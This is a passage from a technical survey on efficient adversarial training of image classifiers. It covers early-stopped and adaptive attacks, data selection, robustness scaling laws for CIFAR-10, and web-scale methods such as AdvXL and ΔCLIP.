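### Stopping once the network is fooled

Friendly adversarial training attacks every image but stops early on the easy ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, introduced it mainly to protect clean accuracy. A full attack can push an image far into the region of another class, where fitting it to its original label disrupts what the network has learned about that class. They therefore look for a perturbation that the network misclassifies only slightly:

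1. Run the perturbed image forward and check the predicted class.
2. If the prediction is correct, take another PGD step.
3. If it is wrong, take up to $\tau$ further steps and stop.
4. Stop in any case after K steps.

With $\tau$ = K this is ordinary PGD. The check adds almost no computation, since the next attack step needs the same forward pass. Most attacks end quickly early in training but take longer as the network becomes more robust, so the method saves less over time. Suppose K is 10, and half the images fool the network after three steps while the others never do. With $\tau$ = 0 the average attack takes 6.5 steps, which cuts the computation from 23 units to 16. With $\tau$ = 3 it takes 8 steps, and the computation is 19 units. The program must remove finished images from the batch to achieve these savings.

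Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, compared friendly training ($\tau$ = 3) with their own method, which adds attack steps during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. The table also gives accuracy under a PGD-20 attack on the Carlini–Wagner loss (CW-20).

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | CW-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
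| FGSM, random start | 82.0% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 40 |
| Free, m = 6 | 82.5% | 48.2% | 47.4% | 122 |
| PGD-7 | 80.1% | 49.0% | 48.0% | 159 |
| Friendly, at most 5 steps | 84.2% | 45.5% | 46.1% | 92 |
| Rising replay count (M-DEAT) | 84.6% | 47.8% | 47.6% | 101 |
| PGD, rising step count | 80.8% | 49.1% | 48.1% | 144 |
| TRADES, ten steps | 79.4% | 51.5% | 48.9% | 456 |
| Friendly TRADES | 81.6% | 50.6% | 48.4% | 234 |
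| TRADES, rising step count | 80.3% | 51.2% | 48.6% | 336 |

Friendly training took 42% less time than PGD-7, partly because it took at most five steps. By the K+1 rule, PGD-5 would have taken about 119 minutes, so stopping early probably saved about a quarter of that. The friendly network was no more robust than the one-step network, which trained in less than half the time, but the friendly network was two points more accurate on clean images.

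Early stopping was much more useful with TRADES. It nearly halved training time, lowered robustness by less than a point under either attack, and raised clean accuracy by two points.

### Adding steps during training

Long attacks are probably unnecessary at the start of training, because a new network is easy to fool. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to free training with DEAT, which begins with one pass per batch and later adds more. The simplest version adds a pass every three epochs. Another adds one whenever training accuracy exceeds 40%, but CIFAR-100 required a lower threshold of 20%.

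The automatic version, M-DEAT, instead tracks the total size of the pixel gradients on the attacked images. A small gradient suggests that the attack is near a peak in the loss. If the total rises above a threshold, M-DEAT adds a pass and raises the threshold. The attack already computes these gradients, so the rule needs almost no extra computation.

Wang and colleagues justify the rule with a proof that the gradient's size gives a lower bound on how sharply the loss surface bends. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at some point within the allowed radius. Attacks on real networks often end at the edge of the allowed range, where the loss may still be rising, so the experiments support the rule better than the proof does.

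In the 50-epoch runs, M-DEAT was 18% faster than free training with m = 6 and about as robust. Raising the number of steps during PGD training saved only 9% of the time compared with PGD-7, while the same change saved 26% with TRADES. AdvXL, a method for web-scale image data, also trains against weak attacks before strong ones.

On short schedules, DEAT has little advantage over one-step training. With a cyclic learning rate and half precision, M-DEAT reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD-100 after 6.0 minutes of training, and FGSM with a random start reached 43.9% after 5.6 minutes. On CIFAR-100 with a wide network, M-DEAT was 0.2 points more robust but took 27% longer.

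The gradient total also rises sharply when catastrophic overfitting begins, so it can be used to decide when to stop training. Over five one-step runs, stopping on this signal gave an average robust accuracy of 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for the periodic PGD test of Wong and colleagues.

### Ending an attack that repeats itself

Images that never fool the network use the full number of steps even under friendly training. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to end many of these attacks early. With a fixed step size, each PGD step depends only on the current perturbation. If the attack returns to a perturbation it has already tried, it will repeat the same sequence, so stopping there can't change the result. The method stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and checks for a match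 after every step.

They tested cycle detection when evaluating 12 public robust networks with attacks of up to 1,000 steps. It reduced the number of steps by 42% to 96% on ten of the networks and by less than 2% on the other two, without changing robust accuracy. They suggest that cycle detection could speed up adversarial training too, but they didn't test that.

It would probably save very little in training, where an attack usually has ten steps or fewer. Among images that withstood the attack, the median number of steps before stopping was at least 33 on every network. Images that fooled the network took a median of two or three steps, but friendly training already stops the attack early on those.

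### Choosing among extra images

Pruning seems to conflict with the finding that robust learning needs much more data than ordinary learning. Many of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks are trained on hundreds of thousands of unlabelled images, or millions of synthetic ones, in addition to the original 50,000, and studies of scaling laws have measured how robustness grows with dataset size.

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, reconcile the two by keeping all the original images and pruning only the extra ones. Their best method works as follows:

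1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to label the extra ones.
2. Take each extra image's features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, and group them into clusters.
3. Rank the images by the difference between their distances to the two nearest cluster centres. A small difference suggests that an image lies near a class boundary.
4. Select a mixture of boundary images and others. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the synthetic images, the best mixture had 40% boundary images.

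The selection happens once, before adversarial training, and needs no attacks. Ghosh and colleagues tested it with a wide network and TRADES, using either 500,000 images from the web or a million synthetic ones. The times don't include generating the synthetic images.

| Extra images used | Web: AutoAttack | Hours | Synthetic: AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 10.7 | 49.2% | 10.7 |
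| Random 20% | 54.2% | 14.3 | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| Selected 20% | 57.8% | 14.8 | 57.2% | 15.3 |
| All, stopped at epoch 100 | 57.6% | about 14 | 55.9% | about 14 |
| All, full schedule | 58.6% | 28.5 | 58.4% | 57.1 |

Training on the selected images gave results at least three points better than training on a random 20%, and within about a point of training on all of them. The training set still had 150,000 or 250,000 images, three to five times as many as the original CIFAR-10, whereas Li and colleagues kept only 15,000. A large pool of extra images can therefore be very redundant even though the original training set is too small.

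Most of the time saved comes from stopping earlier. Ghosh and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images whatever the size of the dataset, so a smaller dataset doesn't make an epoch faster. Networks trained on selected data reached their best robustness after about 100 epochs, compared with 200 for all the web images and 400 for all the synthetic ones. When training on all the web images was stopped at epoch 100, the network came within 0.2 points of the one trained on the selected 20%. With synthetic images the gap was 1.3 points, though a learning-rate schedule designed for 100 epochs might have narrowed it.

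Selection saves more time when the synthetic images still have to be generated. Generating a million took 3.9 hours on one A100 graphics card. Ghosh and colleagues also fine-tuned the image generator to favour boundary images, so it had to make only 200,000. Fine-tuning and generation together took 1.2 hours, and the resulting network scored 57.4% under AutoAttack. The whole process took 15.7 hours instead of 61.0, but about 43 of the 45 hours saved came from the shorter training run.

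A test on chest X-rays gave a similar ranking, with less certainty. It used 852 labelled images and about 5,900 extra images from another collection. Robust accuracy was 53% with a random 10% of the extra images, 56% with a selected 10% and 58% with all of them. The test set had only about 170 images, so the three-point advantage of selected images over random ones is about five X-rays.

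## Dividing a fixed compute budget (2023 to 2024)

The methods so far mostly take a network and a dataset as given and look for a cheaper way to train one on the other. With a fixed amount of computation, the choice is how much to spend on a larger network, more images or a stronger attack. Let $N$ be the number of parameters (the network's weights), $D$ the number of training images, each used once, and $K$ the number of attack steps. A training run then takes about

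$$C = c \times u(K) \times N \times D$$

Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ images, using a $K$-step attack, takes $c\,u(K)\,N\,D$ FLOPs. Here $c$ is the number of FLOPs per parameter in one forward pass, and $u(K)$ is the number of forward-pass units per image, which is $2K+3$ for PGD training and $2K+7$ for TRADES. With a fixed budget, doubling the network's size halves the number of images it can train on. Cutting a TRADES attack from ten steps to four allows 1.8 times as many images.

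### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a network will do from the resources used to train it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential one for language models in 2022:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on test data. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large. Once the constants are known, anyone can calculate the best $N$ and $D$ for a budget before training starts. For language models, Hoffmann's group found that as the budget increases, $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate.

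### A single law for 320 networks

For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the network size from 36 million to 266 million parameters and the number of attack steps from one to ten. They also compared PGD training with TRADES, 100 epochs with 400, and training with and without a million synthetic images.

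They then divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The constant depends on the unit of compute, so the exponent is the useful part. An exponent of 0.01 means that ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

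Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra compute helps robustness much less than it helps ordinary accuracy. The comparison is indirect because they took the growth rate of ordinary training from earlier work and did not fit the same law to ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille had found that making networks deeper helped robustness more than ordinary accuracy.

The small exponent may also reflect the training recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a network with a published score of 63.58% and reached only 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. Their best network scored 60.14%. If their largest runs scored lower than the recipe allows, the fitted curve is too flat.

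The amount of data matters even more. These runs used at most about a million distinct images, so extra compute went into larger networks, longer attacks or more passes over the same images. By the finer count, the strongest network that Bartoldson and colleagues later trained took about 34 times as much computation as the 59.92% run. The fitted law would predict about 62% for that network, but it scored 73.71% with 300 million distinct synthetic images.

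### A loss formula with a term for data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effect of network size from that of data. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Each network saw almost every image only once, so a larger dataset added new images rather than repeats. All runs used TRADES with ten attack steps.

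The images came from seven versions of three generators. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values indicate better images, and the values ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

Their main formula extends the one for language models. In a slightly simplified notation, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^\beta} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

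with $A$ = 6.69, $B$ = 9.89, $E$ = 0.48, $\alpha$ = 0.24, $\beta$ = 0.23, $\zeta$ = −0.28 and $\epsilon$ = 0.16. The loss is the TRADES loss. Since $\epsilon$ is positive, poorer images raise the loss that remains however much the network and the dataset grow. Since $\zeta$ is negative, they also shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies by fitting a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496$L$, for a 40-step PGD attack. The accuracy limit is about 84% with the best generator and about 76% with one whose FID is 6.79.

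They fitted the first five constants to 40 runs on the best generator's images and the other two to runs on three poorer datasets. The formula accurately predicted the losses on two datasets they held back. It fitted the worst images poorly, so they built a second, more complicated formula in which low-quality data stops helping sooner. A third method uses no formula and traces the lowest loss reached at each level of compute.

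### Why the constant is 7,822 instead of 6

The usual estimate for language models is $6ND$ FLOPs, with $D$ in tokens. Bartoldson and colleagues found that their runs took

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,ND$$

and this was within 1% of the measured value at every one of more than 9,000 points. The constant is about 1,300 times as large as the one for language models. A factor of nine comes from the ten-step attack and the TRADES loss. The other factor, about 145, has nothing to do with adversarial training.

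It arises because a convolutional network uses each weight many times on one image. A language model typically uses each weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in its input. In a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, the first third of the layers works on a grid of 32 by 32 positions, the second on 16 by 16 and the last on 8 by 8. The later layers have more channels, so their weights outnumber those of the previous third by about four to one. Weighted by the number of parameters, the average is

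$$\frac{1 \times 1024 + 4 \times 256 + 16 \times 64}{1+4+16} \approx 146$$

uses per weight, or about 292 FLOPs. Debenedetti and colleagues' measurements agree, with 10.5 billion FLOPs for a forward pass through 36 million parameters. Multiplying about 290 by the 27 forward-pass units of a TRADES update gives 7,830.

### Deriving the best split

For a budget $C$, the product $ND$ is fixed at $M = C/7822$. Write $B'$ for $B(1+\text{FID})^\zeta$. Replacing $D$ with $M/N$ leaves a loss that depends only on $N$:

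$$\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B' N^\beta}{M^\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^\beta}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters and 1% more images would lower the loss equally. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N^* = G\,M^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\,M^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

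Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the best $N$ and $D$ both grow roughly as the square root of compute, as they do for language models. The method that doesn't use a formula gives a similar result for good images, with exponents of 0.56 for network size and 0.43 for data. For the worst images, the exponents are 0.73 and 0.27, so a larger share of extra compute should go toward a larger network when the images are poor.

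### One allocation in numbers

An example budget of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is close to the training compute of the record that Bartoldson and colleagues set out to beat. Dividing this budget by 7,822 gives $M$ = 2.56 × 10¹⁶. For images with an FID of 1.65, $B'$ is 7.53 and $G$ is 0.85, so the best network has about 91 million parameters and trains on 281 million images.

The table compares this split with others that take the same amount of computation. The accuracies are the formula's predictions for the 40-step PGD attack.

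| Allocation | Parameters | Images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split, FID 1.65 | 91 million | 281 million | 71.1% |
| Half that size | 46 million | 561 million | 70.9% |
| As large as the earlier record network | 267 million | 96 million | 70.7% |
| Best split, FID 6.79 | 173 million | 148 million | 65.0% |

Accuracy changes very little near the optimal split. Using a network three times too large lowers it by only 0.4 points, whereas using poorer images lowers it by six points, even after the split is adjusted to suit them. Extra compute also raises accuracy more under this law than under Debenedetti and colleagues' law. At this budget, ten times as much compute would raise the predicted accuracy by three points if enough new images were available.

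### The networks trained from these predictions

The earlier record, set by Zekai Wang and colleagues in 2023, was 70.69% under AutoAttack with a 267-million-parameter network. According to all three fitting methods, this network was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network with the same compute, and it scored 71.59%. They could also match the old record with 20% less training compute.

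The smaller network's gain of 0.9 points is about twice what the formula predicts from the change in size. Some of the gain may come from the training images. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, the earlier network was trained on 50 million synthetic images and the smaller one on 300 million from several generators.

A 366-million-parameter network trained on 500 million samples, including repeats, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. By the 7,822 rule, training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly seven times the budget in the worked example. The network scored two points higher than the 79-million-parameter network and still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. A later version with MeanSparse added reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%.

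### Training a smaller network for longer

A network that will classify many images may be worth making smaller than the training optimum, since each classification then takes less compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network's size takes only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. Their rounded constants give 14%, because the smaller network needs about 2.3 times as many training images. At the budget in the example, the compute saved would offset the extra training compute after about two billion classifications. Shrinking the network to a quarter of the optimal size would roughly double the training compute.

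These estimates may be optimistic for small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images from the fit, because the smallest networks did worse there than the formula predicted. The recommended 79-million-parameter network falls in that range. It did well in practice, and including the omitted runs hardly changed the constants, but a network half its size is a riskier choice.

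The count also leaves out the computation needed to generate images. Debenedetti and colleagues call this negligible, which is reasonable for the million images they used. Generating the 281 million images in the example would take about 1,100 hours on an A100 at the speed Ghosh and colleagues measured. Training would take about 700 hours on the same card, assuming half its rated speed for TF32 arithmetic, a common format for training. Several training runs can share the images, but for a single run, a larger network trained on fewer images could well require less computation overall.

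### The 10³⁰ FLOPs estimate

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. With the constants above, that budget corresponds to a network of about 3 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images. The estimate assumes unlimited perfect synthetic data and no change in the type of network or the training method. It also extends the fitted curve to budgets about four billion times as large as those of the runs used to fit it.

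The formula limits robust accuracy to about 90%, even with unlimited compute. The more complicated formula has a higher remaining loss, which the same line converts to a limit of about 87%. Part of this limit probably comes from the test itself, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. If people would classify all the others correctly, human accuracy would average 90.5%.

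### How many attack steps to buy

Bartoldson and colleagues kept $K$ at ten, so their scaling laws cannot be used to tell whether a shorter attack would free enough compute to train a better network. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the number of steps but used only total compute in their fit. They also trained a model to predict AutoAttack scores from the training settings, and the most useful settings for prediction were synthetic data, the loss function and the network's size. That ranking ignores how much compute each setting requires.

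In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied the number of attack steps, $K$, and, separately, the number of epochs. Some of these runs happen to take similar amounts of compute, which allows a rough comparison. All the runs used a 36-million-parameter network and PGD training, with or without 500,000 extra images. The robust scores come from a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Compute is the number of epochs times $2K+3$, with an epoch always being 50,000 images.

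| Data | Steps | Epochs | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 200 | 2,200 | 88.0% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 | 2,300 | 84.3% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 200 | 7,000 | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 400 | 9,200 | 83.1% | 50.2% |
| With extra images | 2 | 400 | 2,800 | 92.3% | 53.9% |
| With extra images | 10 | 100 | 2,300 | 85.6% | 53.2% |
| With extra images | 4 | 400 | 4,400 | 91.8% | 55.5% |
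| With extra images | 10 | 200 | 4,600 | 89.7% | 57.4% |

In both settings, training with ten attack steps gave about two points more robustness than training with four, but clean accuracy was two to four points lower. On the smallest budget, a longer run with two steps produced a slightly more robust model than ten steps did, with much higher clean accuracy, but used about 20% more computation. The comparison favours longer attacks because the extra epochs in the runs with shorter attacks repeated the same images and led to overfitting. With an unlimited supply of new images, the compute saved by shortening the attack would be more useful.

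We can roughly estimate how much more with the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. In the next table, the budget stays at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the compute saved by a shorter TRADES attack goes to a larger network and more images. The last two columns show how robust accuracy changed when Gowal and colleagues changed only the number of attack steps and the step size.

| Steps instead of 10 | Change in $ND$ | Predicted effect of reinvesting | Measured effect of steps, CIFAR-10 | Measured effect of steps, extra images |
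|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 2.45 | +1.3 points | −3.1 | −4.5 |
| 4 | × 1.80 | +0.8 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| 8 | × 1.17 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 16 | × 0.69 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Using fewer than ten steps loses more robustness than it gains, and using 16 gains about as much as it loses, so ten looks like a sensible choice for standard multi-step training. This is only an estimate, because it combines two recipes and assumes that the number of steps does not change how robustness grows with model size and data.

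Better one-step attacks could change the result. N-FGSM and SORA need 5 forward-pass units per image, compared with 23 for PGD-10. By the same formula, using the saved compute for a larger network and more images would recover about two points, roughly what these methods lose to PGD-10 on the CIFAR datasets. The best one-step methods in Pan and Yao's comparison lose less on CIFAR-10, so they might outperform PGD-10 on the same compute budget. However, Pan and Yao did not test whether using the saved time would improve the faster methods, and larger networks and longer runs would raise the risk of catastrophic overfitting.

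Other recent work varies the number of attack steps without equalising the compute. *TAET* (2025), which studies datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others, tried attacks of 5 to 40 steps. Accuracy under attack generally peaked at 30 steps, but an epoch took 208 seconds, compared with 85 at ten steps. The paper recommends ten steps as a compromise. Two studies of language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), strengthen the attack as training goes on, which mixes the effect of a longer attack with that of more training. No published scaling law for adversarial training seems to include the number of attack steps as a variable alongside network size and data.

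## Adversarial training on web-scale image data (2024 to 2026)

The budget formula in the last section doesn't account for image size, which affects how much computation a vision transformer needs. The transformer cuts each image into square patches, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to their number. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this to run adversarial training on more than a billion web images. Its method, AdvXL, uses small images and weak attacks for most of the training. A network with a billion parameters trained this way reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network.

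### The AdvXL schedule

The largest run, with a network called ViT-g, went as follows:

1. Take a text encoder from a CLIP-style model that has already had ordinary training, and freeze its weights.
2. Shrink captioned web images to 84 by 84 pixels, attack them with two PGD steps, and train the image encoder to match them with their captions. This stage covers 5.12 billion images, or about four passes over a dataset called DataComp-1B.
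3. Switch to ImageNet at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, and train for 30 epochs with three attack steps.
4. Train for five more epochs at 336 by 336 pixels.

The two smallest networks, ViT-B and ViT-L, pretrain on 112-pixel images with one attack step, and skip the 336-pixel stage.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the text encoder has to supply the targets. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ in a batch of $n$, and $t_i$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The loss is

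$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant. The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for an image from all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand one is the probability of picking the right image for a caption. The attack changes the images to raise this loss.

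The captions add little computation. The attack does not change them and the text encoder is frozen, so each caption needs only one forward pass, however many steps the attack takes. The size of the text encoder had almost no effect on robust accuracy, which was 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3% for the three sizes.

### What small images and weak attacks lose

Wang and colleagues tested the design on ViT-B, which they pretrained for 200 epochs and fine-tuned for 20, both on ImageNet. The accuracies below were measured after fine-tuning, but the compute column covers only pretraining.

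| Pretraining input | Pretraining compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.00 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 0.50 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 pixels, one block covering a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 224 pixels, a random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Using 112-pixel images cuts pretraining computation by 75% and lowers robust accuracy by two points. Fine-tuning still takes as much computation as before, so the whole run takes 64% less computation by the more detailed count. Shrinking images also works better than dropping patches, probably because a small image still shows the whole scene.

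Using more attack steps during pretraining brought no benefit. Final robust accuracy was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps, and clean accuracy fell slightly as the number of steps increased. Going from three steps to one reduces the computation per image from the equivalent of 9 forward passes to 5. During fine-tuning, a single step lowered robust accuracy by about two points, but two steps (52.3%) did almost as well as three (52.5%).

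One-step training did not cause catastrophic overfitting here, though it can. The network pretrained on 112-pixel images scored 39.3% under PGD-20 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 13 points, while using the same computation for more pretraining gave much worse results.

The savings depend on the type of network. Wang and colleagues couldn't train a Swin Transformer on small images, because it processes features in 7-by-7 windows and a 112-pixel image leaves only a 3-by-3 grid at the last stage. ConvNeXt worked with small images and beat the transformer by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone, but a larger version trailed by 3.7 points after training on 400 million web images.

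### The saving on the ViT-g run

ViT-g uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an 84-pixel image has 36 patches and a 224-pixel image has 256. The compute for each stage, measured in forward passes on a single patch, is the number of images times the patches per image times $2K+3$, where $K$ is the number of attack steps.

| Stage | Images | Patches per image | Attack steps | Units per patch | Total, billions of units |
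|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 pixels | 5.12 billion | 36 | 2 | 7 | 1,290 |
| 224 pixels | 38.4 million | 256 | 3 | 9 | 88 |
| 336 pixels | 6.4 million | 576 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| Whole run | 5.16 billion | – | – | – | 1,412 |
| Same images, all at 224 pixels | 5.16 billion | 256 | 3 | 9 | 11,900 |

AdvXL reduces the computation by a factor of 8.4. Nearly all of this comes from the smaller images, which have a seventh of the patches. The weaker attack contributes a factor of only 1.3. The reduction is larger when pretraining is longer. For the ViT-B run on ImageNet alone, the same count gives a factor of 4.6, because fine-tuning makes up over 40% of that run, compared with less than 10% of the ViT-g run.

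Wang and colleagues estimate the saving at about 20 times, compared with training on 5.12 billion images at "full resolution" with strong attacks. Counting patches gives a saving of 19 times if full resolution means 336 pixels, so they probably assumed that every image would be as large as those in the last stage. Few people would train that way, so 8.4 times is the fairer estimate.

The published compute total for ViT-g is 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations. This matches a count that includes one forward pass for each attack step and one for the update, leaves out backward passes, and treats each multiply-add pair as one operation. Including the backward passes and counting multiplications and additions separately gives about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The totals for the other networks use the same method as the published figure, so comparisons among them still hold, and ViT-g took 12 times as much computation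 as the earlier record network. It took only about twice as much as the CIFAR-10 record model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

### Larger networks need more images

Wang and colleagues then varied the network and the dataset. This table shows their own count of the compute, relative to the ViT-B run. ImageNet-21K has 13 million labelled images, and LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images.

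| Network | Data besides ImageNet | Pretraining images seen | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
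| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, replacing ViT-L with ViT-H more than tripled the computation and added 0.2 points of robustness. Replacing ImageNet with the more varied ImageNet-21K added 1.4 points without extra computation. At a compute of 16 to 18, the smaller network trained on more images beat the larger one trained on fewer, although the two runs also differed in image size and number of attack steps.

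From the first row to the last, each tenfold increase in compute added about eight points of robustness, well above the three points that Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts at their CIFAR-10 budget. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because AdvXL's larger runs also added new kinds of real images, while the formula was for one source of synthetic images.

The last stage of the ViT-H run, at 336 pixels, added less than 3% to the run's computation. The network's accuracy was 68.2% under PGD-20 before this stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack, normally the harder test, after it. Part of the gain may come from testing on larger images, since an earlier ConvNeXt scored 57.7% at 224 pixels and 59.4% at 320 with the same weights. A percentage point or two of AdvXL's published lead over networks tested at 224 pixels is therefore probably due to its larger test images.

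ViT-g was trained against perturbations that limit the change to each pixel value, but it was also robust to other kinds. Against perturbations limited by their Euclidean size (the ℓ2 norm), its accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network. Against perturbations limited by the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), its accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

### Training CLIP adversarially from the start

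AdvXL produces a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a robust replacement for CLIP without fine-tuning on ImageNet. Two of the four researchers had worked on AdvXL, and the other two on the CIFAR-10 scaling laws.

Their model, ΔCLIP, has a ViT-H image encoder and learned from DataComp-1B in three stages:

| Stage | Image size | Images | Attack steps | Radius | Share of computation |
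|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 112 pixels | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 | 54% |
| Second | 224 pixels | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 | 28% |
| Third | 336 pixels | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 | 19% |

The shares are based on the same patch count as before. Half the captions came from the web, and the other half were more detailed ones written by a model. The training loss also rewarded the network for generating the caption, which improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments.

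By this count, training the image encoder took about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly twice as much as AdvXL's ViT-g. Ordinary pretraining of OpenAI's large CLIP encoder took a similar amount, about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs for 12.8 billion images at 224 pixels. Using small images therefore offset nearly all the computation that the attack added. The count excludes the part of the network that generates captions and the text encoder, which came from a separate run on clean images with the same schedule.

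Fine-tuning an existing CLIP takes far less computation. FARE's two epochs on ImageNet use roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about 1/600 of ΔCLIP's total. The table shows what ΔCLIP gained from the extra computation. It lists the versions of TeCoA and FARE fine-tuned at 4/255, and the robust scores come from two of AutoAttack's attacks on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine other datasets, clean | Nine other datasets, 4/255 |
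|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

ΔCLIP more than doubles the robustness of the fine-tuned models on the nine other datasets, and its average clean accuracy matches the original CLIP's. The largest gap is on Stanford Cars, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE scored 12.7%. The exception is EuroSAT, the set of satellite photographs, where ΔCLIP scored 5.0% under attack and FARE scored 11.1%. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT was also lower than the original CLIP's, at 37.8% compared with 61.4%.

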